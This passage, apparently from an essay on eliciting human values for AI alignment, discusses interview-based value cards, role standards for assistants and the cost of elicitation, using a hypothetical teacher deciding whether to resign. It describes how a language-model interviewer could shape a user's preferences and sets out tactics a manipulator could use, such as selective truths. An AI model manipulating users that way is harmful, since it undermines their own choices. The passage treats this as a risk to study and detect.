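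Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, deals more directly with the choices hidden in Nadia's card. He treats whatever a language model writes as a candidate reading, which a person accepts, revises or rejects. He says a good process should preserve ambiguity, offer several defensible readings, show the evidence for each, state its own limits and check that each part fits the whole. Nadia might see one card about leaving well and another about being respected, each beside the remarks that support it. She could then notice that the first card left out her pay. She would still be choosing among cards that a model wrote. Razeghi also offers only principles for designing such a process and doesn't test them in an experiment.

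### What if the interview changes her mind?

Suppose Nadia decides by the end of the interview to stay until the summer. She may have cared about her pupils all along and needed reminding, she may have had no settled view and formed one as she talked, or the model may have talked her out of leaving. The transcript and the card could be identical in all three cases, and she could sincerely endorse the card in each. If so, a developer can't tell whether the interview revealed a value she already held or created a new one.

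In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review a good deal of evidence that this worry is justified and call elicitation itself "an intervention in preference formation". For example, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak. Interviews may therefore most influence people whose views are least settled, who also have the most to gain from a chance to reflect. Participants in the moral graph trial said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. That would be true whether the interview had uncovered their values or helped to create them.

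Clicks aren't neutral either. Offering Nadia only two answers frames her decision, and a chatbot that writes a resignation letter whenever someone complains about work will affect how many people resign. If Taylor is right that people's understanding of their feelings partly shapes those feelings, any serious conversation may change Nadia.

Developers can still measure how much an interviewer influences the card. Alongside the usual consistency checks, they could randomly assign people to interviewers with different instructions, then have someone else interview them a few weeks later. If an interviewer told to explore loyalty and another told to explore independence produced nearly the same card, the card would probably reflect something about Nadia. If the cards differed, the developers would know that the interviewer mattered, but not which card she should live by.

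### Can any test separate reflection from manipulation?

Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as governing how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. They want changes in values to be coherent, endorsed on reflection, well grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and empowering. Protection from manipulation can't serve as the test, because it assumes we can already recognise manipulation. The other four are more useful, but a skilled manipulator who wanted Nadia to stay could satisfy each of them.

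| Requirement | How the manipulator could meet it | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Appeal only to values she already holds | Which of her values should give way |
| Endorsement on reflection | Persuade her to endorse the change as well | How long she should reflect, and with whose help |
| Good evidence | Tell her only truths that favour staying | Which truths are relevant |
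| Empowerment | Urge her to keep her options open and never decide | Which options are worth keeping |

A different approach is to judge the conversation instead of its result. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, recommend that researchers focus more on inquiry, in which the two sides reason together, and less on persuasion. Chen and colleagues similarly cite the view that manipulators infiltrate someone's decision-making instead of engaging with them openly.

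These ideas suggest some practical tests. Would Nadia still want to stay if she learned that her school had paid for the chatbot? Did the interviewer give her the best case for leaving? Would it have questioned her as closely if she had wanted to stay? These tests are more useful than asking whether she ended up with the right values, because people who disagree about whether she should resign could still agree that a bad interview had failed them.

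Richer ways of asking people still depend on the value judgement that people should make up their minds openly and for reasons they know about. Many people would make exceptions. A campaign that uses frightening pictures to put teenagers off smoking might fail a test of open reasoning, but plenty of parents would still support it.

I know of no criterion that avoids such judgements altogether. Edelman and colleagues similarly note that when economists try to correct preferences for missing information, someone has to decide what counts as full information. The same objection applies to Edelman and colleagues' own proposal that a better value should correct an error or omission in an older one, because someone has to decide what counts as an error.

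### Standards for a role

If developers must make some value judgements, it may be better to judge what makes a good assistant than what is good for each user's life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that one person's preferences are a poor target for a general-purpose assistant because they change over time and conflict across contexts. They propose aligning the assistant with the ideal of a good assistant instead, and aligning other systems with standards suited to their roles.

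On this view, a good assistant might write Nadia's letter, mention her notice period and leave the decision to her. It would not need to know whether she was leaving out of kindness or anger, just as a locksmith can fit a good lock without knowing why the customer is nervous. A role can also limit how much an assistant influences the user. We expect a careers adviser to question a client's plans, but most of us would object if a word processor did.

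This approach avoids much of the need to infer individual values, but developers of an exercise app would still need to find out whether John would enjoy swimming. Someone also has to set the standards, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate them. If a school supplied Nadia's chatbot, it might want departing teachers to hear about the benefits of staying, while the teachers would want help without being urged to stay. Developers would have to ask both sides what they could accept and interpret the answers like any others. But people can read and dispute a public standard more easily than a private profile of someone's motives.

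### Is it worth fifteen minutes?

The median participant took 15 minutes to complete the moral graph process. At that rate, 500 people would need about 125 hours to answer three questions. If a comparison takes one minute, they could have made 7,500 in the same time. The process also used about 35,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per person, or roughly 17.5 million for 500 people. Although computing gets cheaper, people's time does not, and participants may lose patience if every disagreement leads to an interview.

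Collecting cards would be easier to justify if each one applied to many questions. Klingefjord and colleagues tested this by showing participants a mixture of cards and asking which would be wise to apply to the question they had picked. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards written for that question and 38.3% of those written for others. The cards may have applied across questions, or they may have been so general that they fitted any question. The software had also selected cards that resembled the participant's own, which would make the two rates more alike.

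The trial also doesn't show whether the most important benefit, serving users better, would follow, because it produced a graph but no model trained on it. Zhao and colleagues' method takes less of people's attention, but their participants had to let software record their screens for at least four days, which many people would refuse.

Combining clicks with interviews looks more practical. A click is enough to find out which of two resignation letters is clearer. Where annotators disagree, or where a mistake could cost someone their income, a developer could interview a small sample, using both human interviewers and at least two different language models. The developer could then check whether the reasons participants gave predicted their choices when the details changed, for instance when Nadia's letter said she was leaving just before the exams.
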